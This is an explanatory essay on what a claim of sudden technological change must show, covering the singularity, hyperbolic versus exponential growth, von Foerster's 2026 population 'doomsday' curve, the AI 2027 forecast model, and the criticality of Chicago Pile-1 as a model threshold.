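# What a claim of sudden technological change has to show: nanotechnology, the singularity and the demand for a specific cause

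## What is being claimed, and what critics ask for

People who forecast sudden technological change claim that a particular invention will transform the world abruptly when it arrives, beyond any general speeding-up of progress. Since the 1980s, the discussion has mostly been about two inventions, a machine that builds objects atom by atom and a machine more intelligent than any person. Writers who expect such a sudden change often call it "the singularity", though the word has several other uses.

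The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the assembler, a molecular machine that would build objects, including copies of itself, by placing atoms or molecules precisely. He argued that engineers could have designs ready before the first assembler worked. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" among forecasters with a 1993 essay. The essay predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. The economist Robin Hanson objects that an accelerating trend does not support claims of sudden change. He says advocates have to explain what happens at the chosen point, why it happens there and why the change is so large.

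### Possible, faster, sudden

The dispute is hard to follow because people often make three different claims together: that a capability is physically possible, that progress is accelerating, and that an abrupt change will come at a particular point.

An advocate needs physics and engineering to show that a capability is possible. In *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, a message to an internet mailing list, Hanson (1998) accepted that descendants who kept improving their technology for a billion years might well build superhuman machines and a world that people today could hardly picture. He disagreed with Vinge about timing. As Hanson read it, Vinge's claim was that the machines would appear within a few decades and would remake themselves and the world within a few years after that.

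The date at which a machine arrives is separate from the speed of what follows. *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, an essay on the physicist Michael Nielsen's website, divides Vinge's scenario into three steps: people build computers of at least human intelligence, say within a hundred years; those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence; and the result transforms the world beyond recognition. A reader could be certain that such computers will arrive within a hundred years and still have no opinion about how rapidly they would improve themselves. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that an advocate who shows only that very fast growth is physically possible, or that nothing yet known rules it out, has not done enough to make it credible.

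Acceleration means that the rate of change rises over time, and nothing special need happen at any single point. Thorstad points out that even this simple idea depends on the choice of measure. If a quantity goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, its absolute growth accelerates because it gains more at every step, but its relative growth, the percentage rate that people usually quote, stays constant because it doubles each time. Constant percentage growth can also lead to very different futures. A quantity growing at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes twenty.

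A discontinuity is a jump in some quantity far above its earlier trend. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys has doubled every two years for half a century. A hundredfold rise in the next two years would be a discontinuity, but another doubling, though a large change, would not. Advocates often explain such a jump by a threshold, a specific level of some quantity at which a system's behaviour changes, such as enough precision to place single atoms or enough intelligence to do the work of an AI researcher.

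Some advocates try to infer a sudden break directly from accelerating progress. Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, call this the Argument from Acceleration. Its proponents plot trends in computing and economic growth, observe that progress has long been accelerating, and give reasons to expect the acceleration to last several more decades. They infer a singularity, "an event or phase" that will radically change human civilisation before the middle of the century. The premises concern only acceleration, and the conclusion does not clearly claim a discontinuity, since a phase can be long.

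### What "singularity" means

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958, Stanislaw Ulam recalled their conversations about accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the word in the later literature. One is infinite progress in finite time, which Sandberg thinks few writers, if any, find plausible. Another, almost the opposite, is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where growth begins to slow.

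In mathematics, a finite-time singularity is growth that would reach infinity at a definite date if its equation kept holding. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, adopts this strict sense, defining a singularity as an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, and adds that the laws of physics will probably prevent one. Most forecasters instead use the word for a proposed abrupt break in history that technology brings about, usually through machines more intelligent than people. Sandberg regrets that the shared word has encouraged people to dismiss their forecasts as unphysical.

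Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, divided views of the singularity into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong one. Later authors repeat this division more often than any other.

Members of the school of accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, point out that people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. But technology helps produce more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong form of this view is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when future inventions, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

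The event horizon claim is named after the boundary around a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. The argument is that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, so once technology improves on those brains, the future becomes different in kind. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because knowing what a more intelligent being would do requires being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky compares this to predicting the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue, which requires playing at its level. He attributes this view to Vinge and regards it as the original meaning of "singularity". In a milder 1998 summary, quoted in *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Hanson, 1998), Vinge himself wrote that superhuman intelligence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past, without specifying a speed.

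The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop, now usually called recursive self-improvement. In the strong version of the claim, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until minds vastly more powerful than human ones exist. A more recent paper, Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguishes three types by what AI would have to improve to keep progress accelerating: software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production.

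Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people. That forecast contradicts both the strong event horizon claim, that nobody can see that far ahead, and the strong intelligence explosion claim, that progress would outpace the old curve once fast machines took over the research. The long record of Moore's law is good evidence for accelerating change and a reason to expect the trend to continue, but it is no evidence that the trend will break.

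Only the strong form of the intelligence explosion claim includes a discontinuity. Smooth curves rule one out, and the event horizon claim is about people's ability to foresee the future, which might break down whether change is slow or fast.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds that careful accounts of the singularity share three elements, which are acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The acceleration may be in computations per second per dollar, in economic output, or in the timing of evolutionary milestones. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history. Superintelligence means minds so far beyond the human range that IQ scores become meaningless; an earlier definition by Eden and co-authors omitted it because they took it as implied. It is possible to accept two of these elements without the third, as the physicist Eric Chaisson does in rejecting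 discontinuity. He tracks the energy flowing through galaxies, organisms and machines per unit of mass and finds a long acceleration. He expects superintelligence to follow, but sees no reason to rank that step above earlier ones in the growth of complexity.

Eden's "discontinuity" is a looser idea than a jump above trend. It may last a few hours or spread over decades, and a steady trend could carry humanity through the slower kind. Thorstad, who builds on the work of Eden and colleagues, requires more of a singularity hypothesis. It has to specify a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The quantity Thorstad examines is the general intelligence of artificial agents.

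### The critics' demand

In September 1998 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list about, among other things, how quickly a civilisation with nanotechnology would turn the planet into a computer. In *Re: Professional intuitions*, Hanson (1998) insisted on an argument about "*rates* of change, not about eventual consequences". Such an argument has to cover how fast the opportunities would arise and how fast anyone would take them up. A week earlier, in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) had asked for exact meanings for "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining". In *Re: Professional intuitions*, Yudkowsky (1998) disputed the fairness of the demand, answering that a singularity, like the Earth falling into the Sun, would have no familiar analogue to reason from.

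Critics have put the demand in various ways. The arrangement into four questions is the present text's own:

1. Which quantity jumps?
2. What changes at that point that was not already at work before it?
3. Why is the effect so large and fast compared with the earlier trend?
4. What should be visible beforehand if the claim is true?

"Progress" is too vague a quantity for a claim of sudden change, because different measures of it grow at very different rates. Hanson (1998) reports in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that over the last few centuries population had doubled roughly every 70 years, consumption per person every 35 and scientific progress every 15, while computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century. Whether economic growth is accelerating can even depend on the measure. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*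 that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although growth in the world's total output (gross world product) has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years.

Intelligence is even harder to measure. When Yudkowsky spoke of a mind with a billion times a human's raw power, Hanson replied that machines were already that much faster at arithmetic. He proposed measuring intelligence by the income a thinker can earn, or by any other measure Yudkowsky was willing to defend. Hutter considers a simulated society that runs faster and faster, along with everything in it. Its members would notice no difference, and people outside would soon be unable to follow what went on. Computing speed would certainly have exploded, but it is not obvious that intelligence would have.

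The process some advocates cite, in which smarter minds build smarter minds, is already under way. Hanson gives the examples of people learning more in school, companies improving their products, and AI programs getting better as researchers work on them and the field collects ideas. For one point in this process to be special, something has to begin there or some obstacle has to disappear. A machine that could do all of AI research, when earlier machines had only helped with parts of it, would be a candidate. In his essay on economic growth, Hanson sets conditions that a technology would have to meet to bring on very fast growth, finds that no technology so far appears to have met them, and asks anyone with a candidate to explain why it would.

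Something new can still have a small effect, so the size of the change needs its own argument. Thorstad reports that most advocates envisage machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. A mechanism that doubled machine intelligence once and then stopped would fall far short of that. The speed of a change can be judged only against a trend. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in world product of more than 30 per cent a year. Hanson's growth figures for 1995, 2.0 per cent for consumption per person and 1.4 per cent for population, add up to 3.4 per cent. A rise from 3.4 to 30 per cent within a year or two would be a discontinuity, while the same rise over eighty years would be an acceleration and would need a different explanation.

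Asking what should be visible beforehand helps to distinguish a sudden change from one that only surprises people. Sandberg turns a sketch of Yudkowsky's into a small model in which human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence rises in a straight line, *Y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*, from a very low start. People are bad at telling one subhuman level from another, so the intelligence they perceive looks more like *e*^(*a* + *bt*). Machines seem stuck for years, then appear to leap as they cross the narrow human range, although their intelligence has risen at a constant rate throughout. Anyone who holds this view should be able to produce, before the crossing, a measure on which machines are already rising steadily. Someone who predicts a real discontinuity should expect the same measure to look unremarkable until the threshold, and so needs another way to identify the threshold.

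## Why an accelerating curve does not single out a moment

The exponential, the most familiar accelerating curve, does not single out a date for a sudden break, although some other curves do. Forecasters who infer such a break from accelerating progress often date it to the point where the line on a graph seems to turn upward.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal period. Its equation is *N*(*t*) = *N*₀*e*^(*rt*), where *N*₀ is the starting value and *r* is the growth rate. Moving *s* years along the curve gives *N*(*t* + *s*) = *e*^(*rs*) × *N*(*t*), which is the same curve multiplied by a constant. The stretch from 2000 to 2020 therefore has the same shape as the stretch from 1980 to 2000, with larger numbers on the vertical axis.

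Kurzweil and others speak of the "knee" of an exponential, the place where slow growth appears to turn explosive. Its position depends on the scale of the axes. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years, and a square graph shows it from 1980 to 2000, with zero at the bottom and the final value at the top. If the knee is the point where the curve's slope reaches 45 degrees, it comes about five and a half years before the end, in mid-1994. On a graph of the next twenty years, drawn the same way, the knee is in mid-2014. If one graph covers all forty years, the knee is in 2012 and all of the 1990s looks flat.

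A hyperbola, unlike an exponential, singles out a date. In its simplest equation, *N*(*t*) = *C*/(*t*₀ − *t*), that date is *t*₀, when *N* reaches infinity. The growth rate is 1/(*t*₀ − *t*), which equals *N*/*C*, so it rises in proportion to *N*. Each doubling takes half the remaining time. With a century to go, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12½, and infinitely many fit in before the century ends. More generally, if *dN*/*dt* = *aN*^(1+*ε*), growth is exponential when *ε* is zero, and *N* reaches infinity at a finite date for any *ε* above zero.

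A quantity that follows a hyperbola never jumps above its trend, because the steep final stretch is part of the trend. The curve becomes infinite at a date *t*₀, but no population or economy can be infinite, so *t*₀ is only the latest date by which the equation must have stopped holding. It doesn't indicate how much earlier the equation will fail or what will cause the failure.

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that many advocates of a singularity argue only for exponential growth. He compares the hyperbola 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1, with the exponential 2^*t*, which is finite at every *t*. He adds that whether growth in intelligence is exponential depends entirely on the scale, since the same growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A hyperbola still curves upward on a logarithmic scale, and Halley (2026), in *Hyper-exponential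 growth in an epidemic model*, gives world population as an example of a quantity whose history does the same. But another change of scale does straighten a hyperbola. If a quantity *N* grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at time *t*₀, then 1/*N* falls in a straight line and reaches zero at *t*₀.

For population, these rescalings are only a convenience, because we can count people and "twice as many" has a definite meaning. Intelligence has no such unit, and Walsh sets the problem aside by assuming that a reasonable scale exists. But the choice of scale could matter a great deal. In 1998 Vinge imagined a "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. If this were true, which he did not assert, exponential progress in chips would produce only steady progress in what computers can do.

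### The population singularity of 13 November 2026

The best-known date taken from a hyperbola has just passed. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They wrote that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

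They had a reason for choosing a hyperbola. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food and space. People can communicate and cooperate, so the three authors supposed that a larger human population might instead be better at improving its living conditions. They let the growth rate rise with the population, as *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*), which leads to the equation *N* = *K*/(*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*. Then they fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and obtained

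*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

With an exponent so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent.

The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, but the fit gave the date an error of plus or minus five and a half years. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday. The date also depends on the exponent. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the equation, reports a reasonably good fit with an exponent of 1.17 and the singularity near 2100.

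The table compares the equation's value on 1 January of several years with the population reached in or around that year.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| 1927 | 1.88 | 2.0 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.64 | 6.0 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| 2022 | 37.3 | 8.0 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For almost thirty years after publication, the equation's only errors were underestimates. A bibliography kept by the cybernetician Stuart Umpleby includes a 1975 article in *Science* titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" and one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation started to become less accurate only around 1993.

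The growth rate stopped rising long before the total population left the curve. According to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, the rate peaked in 1963 at over 2 per cent a year and was below 1 per cent by 2020. The equation requires a rate that never stops rising, and it gives 14 per cent for 2020. The total stayed close to the curve for so long because the population had been running ahead of it. In 1970 the world population was growing at 2.1 per cent a year, according to the World Bank series in FRED's *Population Growth for World*, while the equation required only 1.7. In 1987 the total still fitted the forecast, 24 years after the growth rate had peaked.

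The trend broke because people had fewer children. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) reports that the world's birth rate has halved since 1960, from 32 births a year per thousand people to 16, and that the average number of children per woman has fallen from five to 2.2. Cohen concludes that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing smaller families. The equation does not, but the paper's closing pages discuss the possibility at length. The paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a means of holding the population steady, and calculates that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level.

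Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported this in 1960. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes it as tongue-in-cheek. In Rocha's reading, its larger point was that past data are a poor guide to systems that adapt and regulate themselves.

The case is strong evidence about extrapolation because the conditions were so favourable. The forecast had a long record, a close fit and a plausible mechanism behind it, and it needed to extend the record by only 4 per cent of its length. According to the paper, Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the figures available in his day. None of this could reveal that the link between a larger population and faster growth was about to break.

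People who expected limits to growth did no better with their own curves. Early in the twentieth century, the biologist Raymond Pearl and others fitted population data with S-shaped curves that level off at a ceiling. The actual population passed each predicted ceiling, according to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*. *Footprints to singularity*, a 2021 paper, combined faster-than-exponential growth with a collapse and predicted that population would peak at 7.2 to 7.6 billion by 2023. The population had passed 8 billion by then and was still growing.

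Hart calls recent population growth "merely exponential", since the population took 48 years to go from 2 to 4 billion and another 48 to reach 8 billion. Our World in Data rejects the label because the growth rate has been falling for sixty years. Two doublings can take the same time even if the growth rate rose and then fell, so whether past growth looks exponential depends on the length of the intervals measured.

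### Kurzweil's event lists

Kurzweil's case for accelerating change rests partly on lists of milestones, such as the first cells, language, writing and the computer. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted how long ago each milestone occurred against the time until the next one, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, which he takes as evidence that evolution and technology form one accelerating process.

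Kurzweil's points roughly follow a straight line on this graph, with a slope that means the gaps between events shrink in proportion to their distance from the present. Events 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago would produce such a line. This kind of series is hyperbolic, and its singular date is the day someone draws the graph. A chronicler in 1500 who remembered recent centuries in more detail than remote ones would have drawn a similar line converging on 1500. To answer the charge that he had picked convenient events, Kurzweil used fifteen lists from different sources. That removes his own preferences, but every compiler lived in the present and could have divided recent history more finely too.

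The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected many of those lists for his own work on complexity, argued instead in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that natural growth follows S-curves and that the rate of change was more likely to be near its peak than on its way to infinity. The early part of an S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential. When a quantity has reached 5 per cent of its eventual ceiling, it is just 5 per cent below the exponential it first followed, far too little to detect in a list of milestones. Pearl's failed ceilings are a reason not to trust Modis's curve either, since the same early data fit a wide range of ceilings.

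In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained more generally that believers in the singularity were so taken with extrapolation that they neglected to argue for the developments they predicted. Kurzweil does argue that technology helps produce more technology, but this supports only continued acceleration.

Ray Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, depends on a threshold he chose. By his projections, the machine intelligence created in that year will be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. If computing power doubles every year, a threshold of a million times would move the date ten years earlier, and nothing about the curve favours either threshold.

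### Whether economic history is hyperbolic

The economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola a firmer basis in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) by deriving it from two assumptions. The first is that each person has some chance of inventing something everyone can use, so technology improves faster when there are more people. The second is that for most of history any gain in output fed more people and left average income near subsistence, so population grew in step with technology. Together these make population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's equation with *k* equal to 1.

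Kremer also tested the mechanism independently of the growth curve by comparing populations that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology. This matches the ranking in about 1500, when Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. But these are only a handful of cases, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals. The model can also explain why hyperbolic growth ended, because people began to have fewer children once incomes rose well above subsistence.

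A hyperbola might still describe output even if rising output no longer produces more people. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted an equation to gross world product since 10,000 BCE. The equation allows faster-than-exponential growth and includes random shocks. In the median projection, output became infinite in 2047. Roodman treated the infinity as a sign that the present course is unstable, not as a literal prediction.

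In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel questioned the premise that growth sped up smoothly as the economy became larger. Figures for population and output before modern times are largely guesswork, and he found little evidence in them for smooth acceleration. They fit at least as well with long periods of roughly steady growth separated by a few transitions, of which the Industrial Revolution is the clearest. Hanson's account of separate growth eras describes this second pattern.

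Population estimates give Garfinkel some support. Annual growth was between 0.15 and 0.3 per cent around 1600 but only 0.1 to 0.15 per cent around 1700, whereas on a hyperbola the rate would rise throughout. The 2024 paper *Global population* likewise finds that growth has sped up and slowed down since the end of the last ice age, and that its pattern changed at times such as the fall of the Roman Empire. A defender of the hyperbola can reply that plagues and wars cause temporary departures from a long trend, which Roodman's random shocks are meant to account for. The data are too poor to settle the matter.

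If the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, very fast growth could arrive without any special event, but a forecaster has to explain why this relation should resume after failing for decades. If history instead consists of steady periods separated by transitions, the forecaster has to identify a specific cause for the next transition, and the spacing of earlier ones is weak evidence about when it will come.

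### The quantity about to peak

In a 1998 exchange of comments on Vinge's essay, the futurist Alexander Chislenko suggested that forecasters go wrong when they choose what to plot, before they choose an equation. People pay most attention, he wrote, to the quantities "that are just about to peak", because those are the most striking trends of the day. They first watched population, which for a time followed a hyperbolic "law". When population growth slowed, they turned to energy consumption, then to expansion into space, and then to computer memory and speed. At each stage, all of history looked like preparation for that one quantity's explosion. Chislenko recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

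Vinge agreed with the observation but thought computing was an exception. He replied that powerful computation is plausibly connected to the creation of superhuman intelligence, which gives an objective reason, independent of the trend, to watch hardware. Energy consumption and space travel had no comparable link to a process that could speed up progress in general.

Vinge's reply gives a reason to expect computing power to have a further effect, which an accelerating curve cannot do. He does not say how much computing power it takes for the effect to begin. Chislenko also doubted that hardware would be enough. He argued that if a computer can model the mind of a small insect, a million times the memory and speed will yield "a lot of very fast insects" unless someone finds better ways to design minds.

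### A faster-than-exponential curve for AI

The same issues arose in 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One of its timeline models extended the trend in a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The measure, called the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. In March 2025 METR reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

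The timeline model gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, the next takes 0.9*T* and the one after that 0.81*T*. The sum of the whole infinite series is 10*T*. Written as an equation, the horizon after *t* months is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ / (1 − *t*/10*T*)^6.6

This has the form of von Foerster's equation with a larger exponent. The 10 per cent assumption therefore makes the forecast curve reach infinity at a finite date, even before anyone adds data about AI.

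In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which objected that the starting horizon hardly affects the result. Suppose *T* is four and a half months and the target is a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours. The model reaches the target in 28 months from a starting horizon of 15 minutes, and in 39 months from one second, a horizon 900 times shorter. With a constant doubling time, the shorter starting horizon would add 44 months instead of 11. Titotal also showed that the curve, when run backwards with the model's typical settings, did not match METR's earlier measurements, and argued that there was too little evidence for this particular shape.

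Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, but defended the faster-than-exponential curve. An AI might need many new skills to double its horizon from one day to two, but few to double it from one month to two. An infinite value is also less absurd here than for population, because an AI that could do any task people can do, whatever its length, would have an unlimited horizon on this measure without having unlimited ability.

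That defence makes it plausible that the curve bends upward at some point. It does not support the specific figure of 10 per cent or the claim that the bend has already begun, and the forecast date depends on both. It also means that the time horizon could reach a singularity with a fairly ordinary improvement in the underlying skills.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model, in which the horizon depends on the computing power and research that go into AI, not just on the date. It puts the full automation of coding about three years later than the old model did, mainly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before then.

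## Sudden changes whose cause could be named in advance

Before December 1942, physicists knew that a large enough pile of uranium and graphite would sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and they knew why. In the last weeks of construction, they could also predict roughly which layer of bricks would make the pile large enough. The chain reaction is therefore a good standard for judging other claims about thresholds, though few big jumps in the history of technology had such a well-understood cause.

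### The chain reaction

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and, on average, a little over two new neutrons. Some of these split more nuclei, while others escape through the surface of the pile or are absorbed without causing a split. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous generation.

Uranium also emits a few neutrons spontaneously. If it supplies *S* of them per generation and *k* is below 1, the total settles at *S*(1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = *S*/(1 − *k*). That is ten times the supply when *k* is 0.9 and a thousand times when *k* is 0.999, but it would die away if the supply stopped. At *k* = 1 the total grows without limit. Above 1 the neutrons multiply exponentially, even if the supply stops.

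Suppose two piles each start with a million neutrons and receive no more from outside, and that *k* is 0.9994 in the first and 1.0006 in the second. After 1,000 generations, the first has about 549,000 neutrons and the second about 1.82 million. After 10,000, the first has about 2,500 and the second about 403 million. Only *k* = 1 separates a shrinking population of neutrons from a growing one, whereas Kurzweil could have chosen a different multiple of human intelligence for his threshold.

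Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago could measure *k* without building a pile big enough to sustain a reaction. A small pile loses too many neutrons through its surface, but physicists can calculate that loss and work out what *k* would be in an endless stack of the same materials. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), a declassified wartime report, describes the method. The group put neutron sources at the bottom of a stack about 2.5 metres square and 3 metres high. They then used indium foils, which become radioactive when they absorb neutrons, to measure how quickly the neutron intensity fell with height.

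In a stack with an effective width *a* of 256.9 cm, the intensity fell by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, every 62.74 cm. With that distance as *b*, the calculation is

*B*² = 2π²/*a*² − 1/*b*² = 0.000045 per cm²

*k* = 1 + *L*²*B*² = 1.032

Here *L*, about 27 cm, measures how far neutrons travel before something absorbs them. This stack contained uranium oxide and one of the less pure brands of graphite. Purer graphite raised *k* to 1.039, and uranium metal raised it to 1.07. According to *The First Atomic Pile*, an account by some of the participants, the project built thirty experimental piles before the final one.

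The same quantities give the radius at which a spherical pile becomes self-sustaining, which is π/*B*. For the mixture of materials in the final pile, the small-pile measurements give a radius of about 367 cm. The finished pile, which was only just past the critical size, had an effective radius of 355 cm, so the prediction was about 3 per cent too high. The builders had allowed a much wider margin. They planned a sphere of about 75 layers and surrounded it with balloon cloth so that they could pump out the air if necessary to sustain the reaction.

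As the pile grew, they made a more precise prediction. Each night they left an indium foil near the centre, and the next morning they measured its activity, *A*. The ratio *R*²/*A*, where *R* is the pile's effective radius, fell towards zero, the point at which the formula makes the intensity infinite. If *k* for the endless stack had been exactly 1, *A* would have risen in proportion to *R*² and the ratio would have stayed constant.

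| Layer | Activity *A* (counts per minute) | Effective radius *R* (cm) | *R*²/*A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 128 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 200 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 265 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 308 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 332 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 344 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no steady level | 356 | – |

A straight line through the values for layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at layer 53. A line through layers 51 and 54 reaches zero at layer 56, which is also where Fermi puts the critical point. Similarly, 1/*N* falls to zero on von Foerster's population curve. But von Foerster only assumed that larger populations grow faster, while Fermi's group had measured *k* in separate experiments. The group's theory also described what would happen after the curve reached zero.

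The group stopped building at layer 57 and first ran the pile, now known as Chicago Pile-1, on 2 December 1942. With all the neutron-absorbing cadmium strips removed, the effective *k*, which accounts for neutrons lost through the surface, was about 1.0006. The intensity doubled about every minute until the automatic safety rods shut the reaction down at about half a watt. The effective *k* had risen gradually as layers were added. A standard approximation applied to Fermi's figures gives about 0.74 at layer 15, 0.96 at layer 36 and 0.997 at layer 54.

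All four of the critics' questions have answers in this case. The quantity that changes is the number of neutrons, and above *k* = 1 the reaction no longer needs an outside supply of them. The effect can be very large because the neutrons keep multiplying until heat, control rods or the break-up of the material brings *k* back down. The warning signs were that *R*²/*A* fell and that the pile took longer and longer to settle as it approached the critical point. With a control strip one centimetre from its critical position, settling took about four hours.

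The reaction's speed depends on the generation time as well as on *k*. When *k* is 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so a doubling time of one minute means the average generation lasts about a twentieth of a second. Most neutrons appear almost instantly, but a small percentage emerge seconds later and lengthen the average. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a Los Alamos report, explains that if the instant neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, their number doubles in a small fraction of a second. Crossing the same kind of threshold can therefore produce either a reactor that people can adjust by hand or an explosion, which matters for anyone who compares self-improving AI to a chain reaction.

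### How often technology jumps

The first nuclear reactor produced half a watt, too little to affect any trend in energy production. The sudden change came in 1945, in the power of explosives. Over a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. An exponential trend through the earlier figures would have taken more than five thousand years to reach that level.

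Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI, looked for other jumps of this kind in 38 trends, including ship sizes, bridge spans, book prices and chess programs (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). For each new record, they extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential and calculated how many extra years of progress the record represented. If the record height for buildings had been rising by a metre a year, a sudden gain of 120 metres would count as roughly 120 years. The researchers called a jump large if it represented at least 100 years of progress, and robust if, in Grace's judgment, it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

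They found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. Another five caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years, and 48 more caused departures that were hard to distinguish from an irregular trend. The table lists the first ten events, with the causes Grace suggests.

| Event | What jumped | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of the tallest structure | None given; it began a century of rapid growth |
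| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | The ambition of its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | A cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | A lasting cable, after years without funding |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | Demand for a weapon to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Aircraft range reached the width of the ocean |
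| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Possibly a new design theory and a valuable crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives by weight | A new energy source, a critical mass and huge spending |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | Rocket range reached the width of the ocean |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | A new class of materials |

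Grace identifies a threshold behind three of these jumps: nuclear weapons, the transatlantic flight and the missile. In the last two, gradual progress in one quantity caused a jump in another. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liners in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But no aircraft could cross the ocean until one could fly some 1,600 miles, and by then aircraft were about four times as fast as liners.

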